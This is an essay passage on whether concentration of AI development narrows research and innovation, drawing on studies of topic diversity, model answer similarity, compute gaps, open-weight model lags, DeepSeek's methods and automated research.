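China is the most important case for AI, and the hardest to interpret. In Frey's account, it grew more open for decades, then became less open under Xi Jinping, who became leader in 2012. Gilder (2026) gives figures for both periods in *Freedom and the Future*, a review of Frey's book for the Claremont Review of Books. State-owned companies shed some 33 million jobs after 1993, and private urban employment rose from 11 million in 1992 to 79 million in 2007. Over 70 per cent of private companies now have a Communist Party cell, and the party has bought "golden shares", small stakes with special powers, in Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

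Frey argues that this is already damaging innovation. Provinces experiment with policy much less than they used to, and loyalty is increasingly valued over competence. Officials chase crude targets such as the number of patents, so companies file worthless patents.

Chinese AI does not look like the product of a system in decline. Chinese organisations released more frontier models than American ones in 2025, and their open-weight models now dominate traffic on OpenRouter. DeepSeek, the best-known developer, began in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund, so its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for research from trading profits without asking a ministry. American export controls limited the chips DeepSeek could buy, which gave it a strong reason to find cheaper ways to train and run models, and it published many of its methods. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have also released the weights of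 strong models.

Frey thinks China's most innovative companies tend to be those without strong political connections. He gives DeepSeek as his example and warns that such companies have little legal protection if officials turn on them. DeepSeek's hedge-fund money fits this account well, but Alibaba fits it badly, because it is one of the country's largest conglomerates and the party holds a golden share in it, yet many outsiders build on its open Qwen models.

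A simpler explanation is that China has centralised its politics much more than its AI research. Several Chinese companies compete hard for the same customers. They also release weights and methods, so rivals can learn from them, as rivals learned from the engineers Saxenian studied in Silicon Valley. In that respect, Chinese developers may be less centralised than the American laboratories that keep their best models closed.

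None of this refutes Frey's theory, which allows a centralised country to catch up quickly by applying others' discoveries. A Chinese laboratory introducing something as important as the first reasoning models would be stronger evidence against it. In February 2025, within a month of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, Xi invited Liang to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. If Frey is also right about political favour, it should make DeepSeek less inventive.

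### Choosing cases to fit the theory

Frey's history covers so many countries and centuries that some were bound to fit his theory. Waber, in *A Decent Book that Could Have Been Great*, complains that Frey uses cartels to explain both why German industry grew quickly in the nineteenth century and why American industry did not. A theory in which centralisation helps countries apply known technology but hurts them at the frontier can explain both results, because the stage can be chosen afterwards to match the outcome. The theory makes a prediction only if someone can identify an industry's stage beforehand, and people disagree about which stage AI is in.

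Jewell, in *Book Review*, an essay for the Arts Fuse, brings up cases that fit less well: the regulated monopoly behind Bell Labs and the state telephone monopolies of Europe and Asia, which pioneered digital switching and early mobile technology. The Finns in the Bell breakup example, who could buy mobile phones two years before Americans, also relied on state monopolies, since the Nordic countries' state telephone administrations had developed their network together. These public monopolies sped up a technology that a monopoly had delayed in the United States.

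Gilder, by contrast, thinks Frey is too generous to central planning, because the figures for rapid Soviet and Chinese growth after the Second World War came largely from the ruling parties. If so, centralised systems may have been poor even at the scaling that Frey credits them with. Some Soviet achievements were certainly real, since other countries could track Sputnik and detect the nuclear tests. Like the Manhattan and Apollo projects, these had a fixed goal and relied mostly on known science.

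## Whether concentration narrows AI research and what models produce

The effect of centralisation is easier to check in AI research than in history, where historians can pick countries that suit a theory. Researchers have published hundreds of thousands of AI papers, and other people have counted the topics they cover. These counts can help us judge whether the field's range of ideas has shrunk as a few companies have come to lead it.

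People who worry that concentration narrows AI often treat three claims as one: that researchers are studying fewer approaches, that models from different companies give much the same answers, and that people who use those models produce more similar work. Any of these could be true without the others, and none has to result from concentrated control. If thirty equal companies replaced today's leaders but all still used the same design, and their models still gave the same answers, the cause would be the technology, and breaking up the leaders would not help.

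### What AI researchers study

The best-known study of narrowing is now dated. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, started with 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before journals publish it. They picked out the AI papers and used a program to group words that tend to occur together into several hundred topics.

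They then measured variety in three ways. "Balance" is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics, and one version is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index with topics in place of companies. Weitzman's measure, which comes from ecology, adds up how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two ideas:

variety = sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of different topics

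Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two topics' shares of the papers and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Suppose two topics each have half the papers. The pair is counted in both directions, so variety is 0.1 if the topics are close (0.2 apart) and 0.4 if they are far apart (0.8). If one of the two distant topics grows to 90 per cent of the papers, variety falls from 0.4 to about 0.14.

Klinger and colleagues found a stall more than a decline in the variety of AI research. By two measures, balance and Rao-Stirling, variety rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning (training many-layered networks to find patterns in large amounts of data) took off, and stopped rising around 2017. By Weitzman's measure, it mostly levelled off earlier.

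In *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) analysed 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 and found that the papers became more evenly spread over topics until about 2012 and less evenly afterwards. The two studies' findings therefore conflict for 2012 to 2017, perhaps because Klinger and colleagues used arXiv. Of the AI papers they found there, 94 per cent date from after 2012, so part of the rise in variety may only mean that more kinds of researchers had started using the site.

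The number of papers about large language models at ACL, a leading conference on natural language processing, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that computer science papers grew more alike at a nearly constant rate. The trend began well before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

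This does not prove that AI research itself has narrowed. If AI grew from a fifth of computer science papers to three-fifths, the chance that two random papers are both about AI would rise from 4 to 36 per cent. The average pair would then look more alike even if AI researchers were as adventurous as before.

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no narrowing in 13,388 papers that were popular on Hugging Face between May 2023 and April 2026. New topics kept appearing, and each month's papers stayed about as varied as if they were spread evenly across 240 topics. The paper concludes that the field is broadening, but this is weak evidence. The sample is only 2 to 3 per cent of the papers on arXiv. An AI model labelled the topics in its own words, so two names for the same topic count as two topics. The monthly number of papers also more than tripled at its peak, which would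 normally bring in more topics, so steady variety could hide some narrowing.

All these studies count topics, which are only a rough guide to approaches. Reading a hospital scan and translating a contract are different topics, but researchers may use a Transformer for both. Topic counts can therefore miss a narrowing of approaches, which is the kind of narrowing that would matter most if Transformers stopped improving.

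If AI research has narrowed, it could well have done so without any dominant company. Klinger and colleagues describe how graphics processors, developed for video games, happened to suit deep learning. Early success brought in money, data and software, which made deep learning still more attractive. They also cite economic models in which each researcher prefers to work on the leading technology because maintaining an alternative would mostly benefit other people. In other models, competing firms crowd into whatever looks most profitable in the short term. More competition could make that worse, whereas a single rich organisation could pay for an unfashionable approach if its managers wanted to.

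Countries do seem to preserve some variety in AI research. Zhou and colleagues found that American papers specialised in a wide range of topics, Chinese papers largely in computer vision, and Japanese papers in robotics. Countries usually moved into topics close to their existing ones. To keep this variety, a single international project would have to deliberately bring in people with these different backgrounds and let them disagree.

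### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one company author with those that had none. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, the company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning. Universities did relatively more research on health and AI ethics.

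The difference is less clear for individual organisations. A comparison of 188 organisations, adjusted for how much each published, produced 18 estimates of the difference. Only five were statistically distinguishable from zero, although all five indicated that companies' research was narrower. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest, along with Google and Microsoft, so being at the centre of the field may narrow an organisation's research as much as being a company does.

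In the closest study to a direct update, *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) examined about 9,250 papers whose authors had also published their code. University teams covered more varied topics in all four AI fields he chose, and papers with a company author combined topics in more conventional ways. Teams with members from both resembled company teams. Houssard suggests that a single company author is enough to shift a team's interests, but companies may choose academics who already share the company's interests.

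The difference was reversed in the code, where company projects used a wider mix of programming languages and university projects often used only Python. University researchers usually write code to support a paper, while companies want other people to use theirs.

Universities and companies also work together less than they would if authors chose partners at random. If a fifth of authors worked for companies and everyone had one partner, for example, random pairing would make 32 per cent of pairs mixed. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied papers in arXiv's main AI category, which grew from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025, and found that collaboration was well below the random level in every major subfield. Random pairing is a demanding standard, since people in any field tend to work with nearby colleagues. And if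 mixed teams drift towards companies' interests, keeping apart may protect some variety, though it would also limit access to companies' computers.

These comparisons are relevant to control because they suggest that a researcher's employer affects what gets studied. But they compare companies with universities, so they don't show whether having fewer companies narrows research. If they all hope to sell a product next year, a hundred companies might study as narrow a range of topics as five would.

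### The compute gap

University researchers choose topics partly by what they can afford. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) analysed about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021. When words such as "GPU" (the graphics chip usually used for AI) and "large-scale" became 10 per cent more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73 per cent. Academics moved towards work that needs less computing power, or adapted models that companies had released.

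*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI could not identify one from a university. In a survey that year, the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget to rent more from a cloud company.

The US government has tried to help through a national AI research resource, whose pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million to set up an operations centre for a permanent version. Anthropic spends about that much on compute and infrastructure every eight hours. Shared computers may also not reach those who need them most. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities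 used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on earlier national systems.

Public money is also going to fewer projects. The NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but the agency made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Allen and Taufer worry that universities will hire and teach to match a few national priorities. A government can therefore reduce the number of separate attempts at a problem without nationalisation.

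Research that uses less computing power can still be influential. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading language conferences and recorded the GPUs reported in each. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of all the reported computing power but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. About 14.5 per cent of these papers were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1 per cent of the others. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) likewise found that institutions with more computing power tend to produce more cited work, but that some highly cited papers come from institutions with little.

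So a good idea can still come from a small laboratory, and other researchers will notice it. But fewer than two-fifths of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected gave enough detail to calculate computing power, and the companies with the most compute now publish less of what they do. Citations also don't show whether an idea would work in a frontier model. Finding out requires an expensive full-scale trial, and a few managers decide which ideas get one. Their choices are probably the main way concentrated control narrows research. Counts of paper topics would hardly reflect this, because papers on ideas that never get a trial are still published.

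### Models that answer alike

Similar research could still lead to products with different characters. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by putting 100 open-ended requests, for things like slogans, product descriptions and metaphors, to more than 70 language models, 25 of which they describe in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, much as Poege did for patents. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

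Each model often gave similar answers to the same request, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

On these figures, a user who wants a fresh idea gains little by trying another company's model. Each extra company in a group of ten similar ones would add little, as with research teams whose results are highly correlated. Jiang and colleagues do not know why the models agree, because companies keep their training data secret. They suggest developers may share data sources or train on text generated by other models.

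Another likely cause is post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to give helpful and acceptable answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that it most consistently identifies this stage as the main reason for a model's loss of variety. If companies all reward answers that most people like, their models can converge even if the companies never communicate. Because this would be an effect of the shared method, thirty companies using it would probably get much the same result.

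### Similar compared with what?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request are bound to be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, because they share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Such pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the level that had seemed striking between different companies' models.

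Some of the effect remains in this test. About 61 per cent of pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, the share was 20 or 32 per cent, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river.

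But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so perhaps human writers would do the same. Neither study compares the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a more general argument about baselines, using exam questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of the questions right. If they were independent and all the questions were equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong on

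0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent

of them. Now suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95 per cent of those right, while each gets only 45 per cent of the hard ones right. Their average is still 70 per cent, but they now agree about 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who ignored difficulty would conclude that the models were copying each other.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in two large sets of test results, most of the apparent excess agreement between models shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model fails on a question because of the same weakness, the question looks hard, and the method attributes their shared failure to difficulty. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence.

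The evidence still has some use in deciding whether more companies would help, because that depends on how a company's models compare with its rivals'. When Jo and colleagues examined OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. Their similarity appeared only when the comparison included other companies' models, which added some disagreement. This suggests that OpenAI's models are more like each other than like other companies' models. If so, a market with only one company's models would be less varied than today's, but adding a tenth or twentieth company that used the usual methods might make little difference.

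Rewording requests can make a model's answers more varied, and it is cheaper than founding another company. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoided clichés. With the best wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of classifiable answers to about 35 per cent. But many more answers became hard to classify, and the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

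Peter and colleagues studied what models say about solutions to climate change and found that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives. Outsiders can build such models if they have the weights of a general one, preferably from before post-training, so the release of weights may matter more for the variety of answers than the number of companies does. Peter and colleagues also point out that when a few models are widely used, their owners can gain power over which topics the public hears about. An owner could use that power to narrow the range of topics deliberately.

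### People who use AI

AI suggestions can make people's work more alike, even though people are free to reject them. In an experiment published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, people wrote very short stories, some without help and some with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept the help, even though it left readers with less variety overall.

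All the writers who had help got it from the same model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether using models from ten companies would have led to more varied stories. If those models had given answers as similar as the ones Jiang and colleagues collected, the stories would probably have been only slightly more varied.

In a 2026 *Nature* study of about 41 million natural science papers, Hao and colleagues found something similar among scientists. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received far more citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a larger gap on a different measure. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among those that did not.

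AI may not have caused all of this. It works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists in those areas adopt it first, and their papers would have clustered there anyway. If AI does draw other scientists towards data-rich problems, it does so because it works best on them. Much of the AI in Hao and colleagues' study was older than today's chatbots, and scientists could use it without depending on the frontier laboratories.

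Bekkerman and colleagues used the full text of about 2.5 million papers to check whether whole disciplines were narrowing. Variety stayed flat in physics and mathematics. Papers in the health and life sciences grew more similar, but much of that similarity came from standard passages that journals had begun to require about licences, data and each author's contribution. The decline in variety became steeper after 2022, which looked like an effect of language models, but most of the decline disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

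So far, language models seem to have changed scientists' wording more than their choice of topics. Of 14,484 common words in papers, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply, perhaps because authors had learned that it revealed their use of a language model.

These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues. A 5 per cent narrowing among AI users would be hard to see in a whole discipline if most of its papers did not use AI. Two randomly chosen papers also share so little vocabulary that the measure could easily miss narrowing within one speciality. And many papers published in 2025 report projects that began before their authors had a capable chatbot.

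Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, thinks AI may reduce the variety of ideas at first, but that variety could then recover. By making work within each field more uniform, AI could make it easier to carry ideas between fields and combine ones that had been too far apart. For example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice a useful feature in a cancer drug because AI tools describe both in the same terms. He expects this recovery only if people treat a model's output as raw material to choose from and rework. The paper offers a theory to test and presents no new data.

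## Whether AI progress has slowed and how closely smaller developers follow

Improvement in the best models has not slowed. It should have by now if control by a few companies were holding AI back badly. However, researchers who all pursue similar approaches can still improve them quickly.

### The pace at the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many tests into one scale. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they came out, and that line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. It was still accurate in June 2026, when it implied a record of 162.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Epoch AI has also extended the index back to December 2021, and finds that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, but a different measure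 sped up at about the same time. METR, a research group, estimates how long a task a model can complete, based on the time people need to do it. That length began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024.

Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made all 23 models that Epoch AI lists as having set either the overall record or the record for non-reasoning models since March 2023.

The leading model changes often, though. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, and according to Epoch AI no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a typical stay of about seven weeks. The leading company changes less often. Of the 12 changes between September 2024 and June 2026, seven were OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models, as one would expect of a leader with rivals close behind.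 OpenAI led without a break for seven months of 2025, and then for another six months from that December.

Companies can also recover quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, ranked Google seventh among laboratories in early September. By late October, Google had displaced Anthropic in first place, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Anthropic retook the lead in November.

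### Cheaper models, mostly from open developers

The OECD figures on entry and prices also look healthy. The number of language-model developers has risen fivefold and prices have fallen steeply, while the number of models on the market rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft to study the newcomers. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon. By December 2025 OpenRouter had offered models from 85 developers, of which 75 made open models and 10 made closed ones. The number of closed developers had not changed since April, so the new competition was coming almost entirely from companies that release their models' weights.

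Demirer and colleagues also found rapid turnover in the models people used. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and none of December's ten most popular models had existed ten months earlier. Models as good as the best of 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper. But customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed.

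Open and closed developers seem to compete differently. In a typical week, providers changed prices for about 10 per cent of open-model usage but only 1 per cent of closed-model usage. Closed developers usually keep a model at its launch price and release a better one at a similar price.

Cheaper tokens do not always lower the total cost of using AI. The OECD warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens per task, so heavy users may pay more. Prices for open models can also rise. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first such rise recorded in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

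### Why a fast oligopoly proves little

These figures rule out that concentration has brought AI progress to a halt, but we can't determine from them whether progress would have been faster under a different structure. Even if twenty equal laboratories would have gained 18 points a year, the present companies' results would look the same.

A healthy rate of innovation can be misleading, as the Bell breakup shows. Inventors were already patenting plenty of telephone technology before the breakup, and researchers could detect the further gain afterwards only by comparing it with related technologies. AI offers no such comparison, because the same few companies and chip suppliers affect nearly every branch of it.

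Several possible causes of fast progress changed at the same time. Between 2023 and 2026, the market for language models became less concentrated, leading developers used about five times as much training compute each year as the year before, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models. People can therefore credit the progress to competition or to scale, depending on which they favour.

Steady gains can hide a decline in research productivity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. If each year's 14-point gain costs much more than the previous year's, the laboratories may be using money to make up for a shortage of good ideas.

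Developers with much less money than the leaders offer a partial test. If only a very large developer can make progress, the smaller ones should be falling steadily further behind.

### How far behind open models are

Most of the smaller developers release open-weight models, so researchers usually measure how far these trail the best closed models. They take an open model's score and find the date when a closed model first scored as high. For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, appeared on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, so K3 was a little over four months behind.

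Epoch AI has averaged the lag for 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists its other recent estimates. TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported an earlier one. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data on task length. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes tests of AI models' hacking skills by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka tracks releases on a fixed general index.

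| Estimate | Basis | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2024 | Several benchmarks | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Capabilities index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
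| Raschka, December 2026 | Fixed general index | About 2 to 6 months |

The early figure is not really comparable with the later ones. Open developers took 16 months to match the original GPT-4, which they first did with Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind. Llama 3.1 was better than the original GPT-4, so it matched a much newer closed model, and the 71 days is that model's age when Llama 3.1 was released.

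The lag may also be longer than four months. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at both four months and 8 points, but at 14 points a year the frontier would take nearly seven months to rise by 8 points. The lag is similarly close to seven months on some more specialised tests, including one on assembling IKEA furniture. It may be longer on these tests because developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, as Epoch AI warns, but have had less chance to do so for new or unusual ones.

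Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI found that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, so this extrapolation deserves little weight.

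Although the lag is small, most people cannot run a nearly leading model at home. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 needs 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people who use the largest open models therefore have to rent them from a company with a data centre, though they can usually choose between several such companies.

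### What followers take from leaders

Followers may keep up partly by copying. They can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, or learn from a product's release that an approach works. They can also train their own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation.

American companies and officials often complain about distillation. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were using distillation improperly and hinted at sanctions, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Outsiders cannot tell how much distillation contributes to Chinese models, because developers do not publish their full training data. It is unlikely to explain all of their progress, since a model that only imitated its rivals would struggle to beat them, and K3 immediately topped a popular coding leaderboard.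 NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that some observers took this as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy American ones.

Even so, open developers have not led overall. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The four-month lag therefore measures how quickly abilities spread from leaders to followers, not how fast the followers would advance with nobody to follow.

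Gilbert's analysis suggests that quick copying could discourage the leaders from inventing, but in 2025 a lead of a few months still paid very well. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar ability, yet handled less than 30 per cent of tokens. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation estimate that closed models took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The reward for leading may have shrunk since then. By August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter were open.

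Followers may not stay open either. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. @IT also reports that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. If the best followers close their models, new abilities will spread more slowly, even if those companies keep pace with the leaders.

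### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that innovated because it was short of compute. It trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export rules. The run took just under two months and cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments.

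DeepSeek saved compute in several ways. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek also developed a way to compress the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, used less precise numbers for much of the arithmetic, and wrote code to work around the slow connections.

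Only the last of these was clearly a response to the export rules. Google had built large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, when it had plenty of chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency only partly to the restrictions.

The method used to train DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, also reduced the computing needed. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose one answer in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. Subtracting the average score, 0.25, gives the right answer a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before an adjustment for how spread out the scores are. The standard method needed a second large model to predict the scores, but this one does not. DeepSeek published the method in February 2024, seven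 months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so DeepSeek was not just copying OpenAI.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how much some developers have achieved with little:

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
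| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |

Better methods clearly matter a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 five months later, with less than a hundredth of the compute. It also beat the original GPT-4 by 20 points with a fifth of the compute. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but the differences are too large to be explained by estimation error alone.

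Comparing Qwen3-235B with gpt-oss-120b gives some support to the idea that a scarcity of chips leads developers to invent better methods. The two models came out within two weeks of each other and used nearly the same compute, but Qwen3-235B, whose developer had fewer chips, scored 5 points higher. However, the margins of error overlap, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

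There are also signs that the shortage holds DeepSeek back. In January 2025, its R1 model was only about five weeks behind the first closed model at its level on Epoch AI's index (Raschka's index puts the lag at 130 days). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, fell just short of the score GPT-5 had reached more than eight months earlier. An updated version in August was about six months behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

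DeepSeek also had far more chips than most researchers. Liang's hedge fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the export rules took effect, while the typical academic has access to about four. Scarcity alone therefore doesn't explain R1, since universities had far fewer chips and didn't produce a model like it. A shortage probably helps when it pushes a capable team to look for more efficient methods but leaves it enough chips to test them.

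### Where the main ideas came from

Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published the Transformer in 2017. It relies on "attention", a way for a model to draw on the relevant parts of a text. A university group in Montreal had used attention for translation in 2014. The largest model in the Google paper took three and a half days to train on eight chips, so many universities could have afforded the experiment. Google used the design in translation and search, and OpenAI later overtook the company. All eight researchers eventually left Google, several to found start-ups.

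Rival laboratories worked together to develop learning from human feedback. In this method, people say which of two answers they prefer, a model learns to predict their choices, and training then rewards answers that people would probably like. University researchers had trained simple programs with human ratings in the 2000s. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind jointly used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, and in 2022 reported that people preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same approach. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on the 2017 project, later helped found Anthropic.

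Reasoning models also came from the work of several organisations. Google researchers showed in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps, and a group from Stanford and Google trained a model on its own successful solutions. OpenAI combined written reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the right result, and released o1 in September 2024 with few technical details. Four months later, DeepSeek published a working method for training a reasoning model.

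Large companies did the decisive work on all of these ideas, which supports Schumpeter's view that size helps. But they drew on university research, and the company that gained most from an idea was not always the one that had it first. If Google had been the only AI laboratory in 2017, it might have kept using the Transformer mainly to improve translation and search, and nobody else could have acted on the larger opportunity.

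These examples are famous successes, so they leave out ideas that a laboratory rejected and nobody else could afford to try. Most also date from a time when companies published freely. OpenAI could build on the Transformer because Google had described it in full. Today a laboratory might keep an equally important discovery secret, and its rivals would have to find it themselves.

### When AI does the research

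A single laboratory's main disadvantage has been having fewer people with different ideas. AI might end the shortage of people. In a 2026 paper described by the Greek news site Infocom, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warn that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. A few thousand people now develop the leading models. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a laboratory can run many copies of an AI system at the same time.

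The companies' own figures suggest that this has begun. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1 per cent in March. In September OpenAI said that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic's share does not directly measure how much faster progress has become. If people still do the other 74 per cent at their old speed, the laboratory completes about 1.35 times as much work. Hinton and colleagues also say that limited hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent a sudden acceleration.

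Many copies of one model may have similar ideas. In the earlier example, ten independent teams had a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. By the same formula, a thousand copies whose results have a correlation of 0.8 would have only a 28 per cent chance. They would match the ten teams only if the correlation fell to about 0.4. Jiang and colleagues found that a model often gives similar answers when asked the same open-ended question repeatedly, though this does not prove that its research ideas would fail together. A laboratory could reduce the problem by using several models as researchers, including its rivals' open-weight ones.

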